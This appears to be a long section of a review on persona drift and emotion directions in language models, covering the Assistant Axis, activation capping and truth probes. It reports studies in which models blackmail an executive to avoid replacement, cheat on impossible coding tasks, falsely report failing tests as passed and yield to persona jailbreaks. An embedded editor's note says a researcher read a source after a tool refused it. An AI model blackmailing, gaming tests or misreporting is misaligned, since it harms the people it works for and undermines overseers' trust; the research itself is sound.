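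Some of these disputes persist because the measurements are poor. Researchers have fairly standard lists of traits but nothing comparable for situations, so it is hard to tell whether the situations in one study differed as much as those in another. Direct observation takes a lot of time, and the camp study needed a whole summer of it. Funder complains that many psychologists, having won the argument that personality exists, went back to correlating one questionnaire with another, the practice Mischel had criticised.

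## How the default assistant character shifts within a conversation

The Assistant persona, a chat model's default character, is the closest thing the model has to a person's average over weeks of daily life. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates this persona from other characters, then tracked where three models fell along it during hundreds of conversations. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All three were open-weight, and none was a frontier model.

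### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, some human (gamer, consultant) and some not (ghost, hive), and wrote five system prompts for each. They combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses per role. The models also answered the questions as themselves. The researchers filtered and averaged the responses the same way as for a trait. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model played the role fully in some responses and only partly in others.

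Lu and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant. For every pair of models, the roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92. The correlations were weaker for later components, and Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to the third component of the other two models.

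The default Assistant fell only 3% of the full range from one end of the first component, but much nearer the middle on the next nine. So the largest difference among these characters is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. This result depends on the list of roles, since a list of only pirates and poets would differ most along some other direction.

For most of their experiments, the researchers used a simpler contrast, which they named the Assistant Axis:

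$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\bar h_i$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation over default responses, and $\bar h_i$ is the average for the $i$-th of $R$ fully played roles. A high reading means the model is close to its default. At the middle layer, the contrast has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. The contrast is safer to use with other models than the first component, which did not clearly pick out Assistant-like characters in the related Llama 3.1 70B. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the Assistant.

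The axis is reproducible, at least in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Qwen axis from 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs. They then built the axis in 30 other languages, and its similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise explains little of this drop. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, and correcting for noise in both the Swahili and English axes would raise the similarity between them only to about 0.41.

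The effect of steering varied less across languages than the axis did. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, together with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training) that told it to play an amoral chatbot. Strong steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate by at most about 7 percentage points, and a language's own axis raised it by an average of 2.1 points more than the English axis did.

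### Four kinds of conversation

To see how readings change during use, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They invented five users for each domain, including a magazine editor and a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and gave each user 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations per domain. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. Another language model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. The model under study received no system prompt.

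The average reading stayed near the default in the coding and writing conversations but moved well towards the role-playing end in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. The broad pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users. But Llama drifted most in philosophy, and Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

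The amount of drift may be unrealistic, because the instructions to the simulated user gave its purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in its conversation partner, which few real users set out to do. But the same instructions applied in every domain, so they can't easily explain why therapy and coding differ. The averages also don't show how individual conversations changed. A smooth average decline could come from many gradual declines or from sudden drops at different turns.

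### How much the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues then asked what moves a model along the axis. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used a linear regression on these embeddings to predict the model's position on the axis during its next response, and a second regression to predict how much that position had changed since the previous response. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position but only about 10% of the variance in the change.

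Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model's reading on the axis high. The reading fell when users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked it to describe sensations or write in a distinctive literary voice, or confided something painful. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message rather than on its previous position. If so, the axis measures a short-lived state.

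The two figures support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. The researchers ran the regressions separately, and neither one uses the model's previous reading as a predictor, so they never directly compare the latest message with the previous position. We can instead work out what a model with no memory would produce. Suppose each reading is a reaction to the latest message plus unrelated noise. The change between two turns then depends on both messages, but the regression has only the later one. If the effects of consecutive messages correlate at $\rho$, the latest message explains this share of the change:

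$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{(1-\rho)^2R^2}{2\left[(1-\rho)R^2+(1-R^2)\right]}$$

At $R^2$ = 0.65, the middle of the reported range, the latest message should explain about 33% of the change if consecutive messages are unrelated. That share drops to the observed 10% if the messages' effects correlate at 0.55, which is plausible within one conversation. A model without memory would therefore fit the data.

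Unfortunately, so would some models with memory:

| What determines the reading | Position explained | Change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message | 65% | 10% |
| A level that the conversation's topic fixes from the start | 65% | 0% |
| A small, noisy push at every turn, which adds up | 47% after 8 turns, 63% after 15 | 10% |

In the second row, the latest message predicts the reading only because it indicates the topic. A few changes of topic would raise the 0% towards the observed figure. In the third row, each topic shifts the reading by a constant amount per turn, and random variation between turns has nine times the variance of that shift. The latest message again indicates the topic, and therefore the total of all the earlier shifts.

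The explanations are hard to separate because user messages depend on the conversation before them. Someone who demands to know what the model feels "when the tokens run out" has usually been working up to the question for several turns, partly in response to the model's own answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Adding the previous reading to the regression would help to separate the explanations, but sending the same message after different conversations would be a better test.

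### What carries over from earlier turns

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues did find a link between turns. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to get 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer on the second turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A reading can therefore predict behaviour one turn later. But the instruction to play the role is still in the conversation on the second turn, and it may cause both the low reading and the harmful answer. The axis also measures only distance from the Assistant, so an angel and a demon get similar readings even though the demon gives more harmful answers.

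*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to repeat its behaviour from one turn to the next, looking at refusal, flattery and factual errors. On one set of unsafe requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The researchers measure carry-over by adding the chance of refusing again to the chance of answering again, which here gives 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The sum would be 1 if behaviour did not depend on the previous turn. It averaged 1.31 over all their datasets, and was highest for refusal and lowest for factual errors.

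These figures probably overstate the carry-over. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent, so a model might refuse two consecutive requests about weapons even if the first had no effect on its response to the second. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the effect shrank. They take this to mean that carry-over needs a coherent conversation, but the effect would also shrink if similar questions tend to get similar answers.

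Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, come closer to the right test because they hold the question fixed. They collected 57 long sessions of real work with coding agents. They copied each session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge scored how well each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. They tried one session on 23 models, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. For example, a model that hedged about having preferences after the filler might answer "Python" without hedging after hours of debugging.

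The latest message was identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from what preceded it. The effect was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions, then declined slightly rather than building up. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had a similar effect, so it doesn't depend on one particular history. Having a real work transcript in the context seems to be a situation that itself shifts the character.

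This result does not necessarily contradict the steady coding conversations in the Assistant Axis study, because the two experiments measured different things. Lu and colleagues took readings while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal. Ding and colleagues also measured only the model's manner and make no claim about its internal state. When they steered a model along one candidate axis, they did not reproduce the change in score.

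The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across all 57 sessions on Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average drop of only 0.165 points, and a panel of five judges disagreed on whether there was any drop. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly every model. But the reminder stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answers to questions about preferences, so the recovery is weak evidence about how deep the shift goes.

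### A default level with variation around it

In Harry and Feng's terms, the R² results suggest that much of the variation in a single model's readings comes from its response to the situation, whether that is the latest message or the whole conversation. The results don't rule out a stable level that the model returns to.

One conversation with Qwen suggests such a return. The user began with a jailbreak that cast the model as a broker of inside information, and the reading fell. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough of these explanations, the reading returned to the Assistant range. The model then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, whereas it had consistently complied before. The gradual recovery suggests that the model has a default and that earlier turns continue to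 affect it, though a single conversation can't establish either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a possible reason for such defaults, which is that post-training leaves the Assistant incompletely defined, and a model talking without a human partner settles into the manner that training reinforced most.

Situations had largely the same effects on all three models in the Assistant Axis study. Therapy and philosophy conversations lowered the reading in each model, and the summer-camp researchers would have subtracted this shared effect before looking for personality. The remaining differences, such as Gemma's drift in writing conversations, could be the beginning of an if-then profile, but three models are too few to tell.

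The coding sessions covered more models, and after the same session their scores changed by anywhere from a 0.15-point improvement to a 0.83-point drop. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The judges disagreed about the average size of the drop, but all of them found more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. How easily a model shifts may therefore be more stable than its state at a given moment, much like the spread of a person's states in Fleeson's account of personality.

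The default also depends on language. Yoo and colleagues measured default responses along the English axis and found lower readings for languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between a language's share of web pages and its default reading. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with persona, because activations in Swahili and English differ in many other ways. Still, a default measured in English is not necessarily the model's default in other languages. The mix of users also matters. The average reading would probably be high and steady for a company whose customers mostly ask for code, and lower but perhaps just as steady for a companionship app built on the same weights.

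### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by limiting how far activations can move from the Assistant. With $v$ scaled to length 1, their method changes each activation as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

If the reading $h\cdot v$ is at or above the threshold $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. If it is below, the method adds enough of $v$ to bring the reading up to $\tau$. Suppose $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), $\tau$ = 4 and the activation is (2, 2), which has a reading of 2.8. The method adds 1.2 times $v$, and the new activation, (2.72, 2.96), has a reading of 4. Ordinary steering would also move activations already close to the Assistant.

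The researchers call this activation capping, although it sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" only for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one, which is clearer.

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of readings from 912,000 responses by the default Assistant and other personas. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is also close to the average reading of default responses, so the floor removes much of the ordinary variation below the default as well as blocking extreme drift. Applying the floor at one layer was not enough, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

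With these settings, harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks originally worked 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so this reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of responses harmful. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same tests, which tends to inflate the result.

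Capping also provides causal evidence, which the regressions can't. Lu and colleagues replayed several troubling conversations with capping applied. In one, Qwen had told a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI, "You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, it hedged and stopped encouraging the delusion. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, and the capped model recognised signs of serious distress. The user's messages were the same in each replay, so the model's internal position must affect how it responds to them.

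The Assistant has some stability even without capping. When the models received the harmful questions without a jailbreak, they gave harmful answers only 0.5 to 4.5% of the time. The jailbreaks were designed to dislodge the Assistant, and the default does often give way when a model is told to be someone else. Lu and colleagues describe models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant, which seems fair.

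Capping leaves the weights unchanged, so the model is no more firmly tied to the assistant character once the developer switches capping off. While it is on, readings below the threshold are impossible at the capped layers, so steady readings there are not evidence about the model's own disposition. The threshold is also specific to the conditions in which the researchers set it. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Capping at that threshold would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages.

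## Emotion directions that do not persist

Readings along the Assistant Axis show that a model's character shifts during a conversation, but not whether the model carries a state from one token to the next or recomputes it each time. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined this question for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. Emotions are a useful case because in people they are states by definition, and someone can be afraid this morning without having a fearful temperament. The study found directions that have large effects on behaviour, but their readings follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token.

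### From stories to vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. With $m_e$ for the average over all 1,200 stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

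$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} m_k$$

This formula contrasts one emotion with the average of all the emotions, while a persona direction contrasts a trait with its opposite. The stories are also about fictional characters, so the model isn't playing a part itself. Things unrelated to emotion sometimes activated the raw vectors. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions in which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most, taking enough of them to cover half the variance, and removed those directions from every vector.

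They then checked that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers took a reading at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. As the dose increased to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell, although only the number in the message had changed.

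The vectors also differ most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found the same axis in two small open models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Gemma 2 27B that had never been trained as an assistant. A second axis, for the intensity of an emotion, replicated less well, and in the two small models it depended on who had written the stories.

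The axes are reproducible, but geometry is weak evidence that a model uses them. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness even in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before any layer has processed them. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models use emotion directions, by removing eight of them from two small Qwen models. This lowered accuracy at classifying tweets as positive or negative by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size did. The difference was not significant on film reviews.

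### What steering changes

The effects in Claude were much larger. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included formatting data and helping someone defraud elderly people. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities with a high reading for "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a high reading for "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

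The researchers then steered the model only on the words describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been level with its rival would now win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with preferences, so the vectors that best predicted preferences also tended to change them most. Because the steering covered only the descriptions, it may have made the activities seem nicer or nastier without affecting anything like the model's own mood.

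In one test of misbehaviour, the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of the residual stream's typical length raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" direction raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. The released model doesn't blackmail anyone in this scenario, because it is too likely to recognise it as a test.

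These effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while subtracting "nervous" made it more common. Adding "angry" at high strength led Alex to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage.

On seven coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" direction strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In one example, the steered model cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

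Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found similar effects in open models. Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97% of the time on one impossible coding task, and subtracting a desperation direction cut this to 64%. Subtracting a direction for "this task is going badly", which they built from stories about everyday work, cut it to 39%, while subtracting a random direction made no difference. This subtraction was about ten times as large as the direction's natural rise before a cheat, so the result gives little indication of how much ordinary cheating the direction explains. Doubling the strength stopped the cheating, but the model then often reported failed tests as passed. Subtracting the direction also reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, though Gemma's cheating did not fall on a second task.

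### Whose emotion, and for how long

In one blackmail transcript, the reading for "desperate" jumped while the model processed the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was high again when the model, as Alex, reasoned about its own situation, so a high reading doesn't show who is desperate.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion directions specific to one character by generating dialogues in which they set the two speakers' emotions separately. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other speaker. Neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant, and renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same directions.

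Readings also change quickly when the speaker changes. The researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Readings at the end of the message correlated at only 0.11 with readings at the colon before the reply, while readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average over the first 20 tokens of the reply.

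The researchers call such emotion representations locally scoped. A reading reflects the emotion relevant to the present text and to predicting what comes next, and doesn't by itself track any character's lasting state. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the vectors follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return to representing Claude's when the story ends.

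A "local" emotion representation can extend beyond a single word. In one test, a user says their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the model's later layers, the reading for "happy" differed slightly between the versions throughout the party description, and much more at the colon before the reply.

### The search for a lasting state

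Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotion signal that persists. They generated dialogues in which a character has a specified emotion but may hide it or be talking about something else, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions it was from the activations alone. On unseen dialogues, the classifier was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and 71 to 83% in the other four conditions. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

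But on ordinary documents the classifier's readings were very low, and even the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. This is reasonable, but one failed classifier is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The highest readings can also be misleading. Hollowell found that 53% of Gemma's ordinary emotion vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, even though the surrounding passages usually expressed the right emotion.

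If the model does keep track of a character's emotion, the researchers suggest that it may look the emotion up when needed. At every layer, a transformer stores two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds content to pass on. A later token compares its own query with all the stored keys and receives a weighted sum of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\,u_j$$

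Here $u_j$ is the value stored at token $j$, and $a_{tj}$ is its weight at token $t$. Suppose a story describes a woman as terrified, and the value stored there would add 5 to the reading for "terrified" at a weight of 1. During a passage about train times, the weight might be 0.01, which adds 0.05. When the word "she" refers back to her, the weight might be 0.6, which adds 3. The information is available throughout, but the reading is high only when the text makes it relevant.

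The study contains some evidence for this. In 16 scenarios about two people with different emotions, a later reference to one of them brought back that person's emotion in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced a small group of attention components in Gemma and Llama models that retrieves the current attribute of a person or thing when the text contains a question about it, though they didn't study emotion.

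In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that any of this amounts to an emotional state. They note that human fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts, and they think Claude has concepts of emotions without any such sustained reorganisation. Nobody had measured these effects in Claude, so they argue from how transformers are built. That argument may be too quick, because the attention weights $a_{tj}$ depend on the content, and emotional content could therefore change what the model retrieves from earlier in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that human emotions persist in a way these readings don't, but they suspect that persistence is the wrong test for a system that can retrieve earlier context at any moment.

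### A lasting tendency without a lasting state

When a conversation ends, its activations go with it, and a fresh conversation starts without them. If a model behaves in the same characteristic way in two unconnected conversations, the cause must lie in the weights or in something the two texts share. We can write an activation as

$$h = f_W(c)$$

where $W$ is the set of weights and $c$ is the text so far. Suppose that $f_W$ gives a high reading for "desperate" whenever $c$ contains a string of failed tests. The model then has a lasting tendency to become desperate under failure, even if the reading is near zero nearly all the time.

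Many ordinary dispositions also persist when nothing triggers them. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a man with a phobia of dogs still has it when he isn't frightened. Mischel and Shoda's network similarly has fixed connections and temporary activations. In Harry and Feng's equation, the level $\tau_p$ and the response $s_p(X)$ would be facts about the weights, while the reading $r$ exists only for a moment.

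The reading on the "going badly" direction can rise when a prompt only describes repeated failures that the model hasn't worked through. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave models a failed test result and a sentence saying that the fix had now failed for the $N$th time. The reading rose with $N$ and levelled off at around ten. Changing the number of seconds the test took had no comparable effect.

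This casts doubt on what looks like a mood in longer runs. In Qwen's cheating runs, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the residual stream over the ten turns before the cheat, then fell to 0.8% by the end of the run. In runs without a cheat, it was still 5.6% at the end. The record of failures was growing too, so a model that judged the situation afresh at every turn would produce the same curve that a person might describe as mounting pressure followed by relief.

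The effects of post-training support the same conclusion. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, again at the colon before the reply. Training raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally charged ones, which suggests a shift in the general level more than a new response to particular situations. The model's average reading for "gloomy" can therefore rise without any gloomy state lasting from one conversation to the next. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model, which the researchers did not test directly.

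Momentary emotions may also contribute to behaviour we would normally call a trait. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. If a model's "loving" activation is consistently high when users confide in it, the model could be consistently sycophantic in those conversations without any sycophantic state persisting between them.

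### What would count against this reading

In a transformer, only the text and the stored keys and values connect one token to the next. The model would therefore have to look up a lasting mood at every token, whether or not the mood was relevant. Evidence for such a mood would be an emotion direction that stays active through long stretches of unrelated text and changes unrelated decisions.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to finding this. They had models write, without steering, about visits to two "zones" with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then ran the text through the model again, steering towards pleasant or unpleasant emotions only during the passages about one zone. After switching the steering off, they asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, but the choice shifted with the strength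 of the earlier steering, clearly in five of seven open models.

So in those models, the stored keys and values carried something that the words did not, which rules out the strict view that the model rebuilds everything from the text. But the effect was about the same size when the passages described somebody else's visit, and it also changed the model's predictions about what a person who had never been to either zone would choose. This looks more like a remembered fact about the zone than a mood. Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Sauers and colleagues in which brief steering left emotion-related traces hundreds of tokens later. The case for a mood would be stronger if such traces affected decisions unrelated to the original episode.

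In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pushed Llama-3.1-8B's late-layer activations from the persona of a terse nurse towards that of an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. The effect did not build up, and after each push the activation moved back by almost the same amount. They describe this as the model restoring itself, but we would also expect it if each new token starts without the last push. Overwriting the stored keys and values in the middle layers did bring the graduate's phrases into the text. The experiment used one pair of characters and one opening question.

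The claim about the weights would also fail if rewording a situation were enough to change the reading, because the model would then have a sensitivity to wording and no real disposition. Even a reading that returns reliably may not be accompanied by the same behaviour each time. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without a cheat reached the "going badly" level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

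---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. The section relies on the Sofroniew page (S10) and Anthropic's summary of it (S11). The researcher reported that the tool refused the arXiv copy of that study as "not to be used" and asked you whether the page can stay as a source. I haven't seen an answer. I used nothing from the page's appendix, part of which the researcher read after the refusal.

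## Whether a direction keeps its meaning when the model changes role

Comparing readings from two conversations assumes that the direction means the same thing in both. If a sycophancy reading rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the model may have become more sycophantic, or the direction may be measuring something else in the second conversation. The second possibility is most worrying when the model changes role, because researchers usually extract trait directions from the default Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* showed that models drift away from that character in some kinds of conversation.

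The most detailed experiments on this problem use directions for factuality and preference. Neither is a personality trait, so the results apply only partly to traits.

### Factuality after a change of role

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They used a language model to write yes/no questions and to rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, then removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "no" were therefore correct equally often, so a direction that only separated the two words would do no better than chance. The generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation,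 such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream as the model processed the answer. This captures how the model represents even answers it would never give. A logistic regression then found the direction that best separates correct from incorrect answers to generic questions. With $\phi(q,a)$ for an answer's score along that direction, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ for the correct and incorrect answers, each set of questions has a margin:

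$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q}\left[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

Suppose the correct answer to the question about sound scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a later conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, because drift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. The margin becomes negative only if incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

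As a warm-up, the researchers told Gemma that it was opposite day and added two exchanges with wrong answers, including that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The margin for unseen science questions turned negative, and so did the margin along a direction for ethics. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%, as the game required. The original direction most likely tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Outside games, that is nearly always the true answer, so ordinary questions can't show whether a direction tracks the expected answer or the true one.

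Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the generic questions together. It now had to follow the true answer even when the game called for the false one. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though the model had written the replies itself. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy changed as follows:

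| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The factuality margin followed much the same pattern, staying roughly constant for generic questions but turning negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the "factual" answers about consciousness include a denial of qualia, which some philosophers would dispute.

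At the same point in the conversation, true answers about sound still scored as factual, and so did false answers about chakras. The direction had not reversed, since that would have reversed the scores on the generic questions too. One interpretation is that the direction tracks what is true according to the character the model is playing, and that this character has unusual views on a few subjects.

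Several further results fit this interpretation. When a script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung with whichever side was speaking. Telling a story doesn't commit the teller to its claims, and a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, while a story about a conscious model that shared Gemma's name had a small one. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid part of the reversal.

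Letting Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation made little difference, so the replayed scripts did not cause the effect. But the researchers tested few conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, which may follow long conversations less well. The effect may also have a less interesting explanation, which is that the direction tracks the expected answer rather than the true one. By the end of the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly, so its readings and answers had reversed together. Including opposite day in the training data removes one source of confusion between true and expected answers, but others may remain.

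Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that a role can change a model's answers while its truth readings hardly move. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five generic characters from the past. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. For all 15 characters, the role shifted truth readings in favour of the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones. But even after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, readings for the believed falsehoods had moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement towards the average true one. When the researchers challenged the fine-tuned model on such a claim, it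 maintained the claim 14% of the time.

The two studies used different models and probes, but they also differ in what came before the question. Sturgeon and colleagues described a character to the model, whereas Gemma's context contained several turns in which it had apparently made claims about chakras. The probe's reading may change more when a model has already asserted something than when it plays someone who would believe it, though nobody has tested this directly. The position of the statement is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements from the user's turn to the model's.

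The effect of steering can reverse as well. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts a "yes" or a "no". Adding this direction pushed Gemma's answers about chakras towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect before and after the conversation. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's approximation $\alpha J v$, the matrix $J$ depends on the context, so the same $v$ can have opposite effects in different contexts.

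Only some of this carries over to personality traits. Factuality is a property of a claim, so its readings could reverse for claims about chakras but not for claims about sound. Sycophancy is a property of behaviour and has no obvious equivalent of that split. But the problem that opposite day exposed also applies to traits. Suppose researchers extract a warmth direction from the default Assistant, which is supposed to be warm. The direction may partly track whether the model is behaving as its character should. If the model then plays a drill sergeant, shouting at recruits could raise the warmth reading, and no test on the Assistant alone would reveal the mistake.

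### A preference direction under an evil persona

Preferences are closer to character than factuality is. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated whether different personas share a representation of what they like. They repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, fiction and harmful requests. They then gave each task a score, called its utility, so that the scores fitted the observed choices as well as possible. A linear probe learned to predict the utility from the activation $x$ at the end of the prompt:

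$$\hat\mu = w\cdot x + b$$

The researchers trained $w$, which they call the preference vector, on the Assistant with no persona prompt. Its predictions correlated with the utilities of unseen tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and nearly as strongly on topics missing from the training data.

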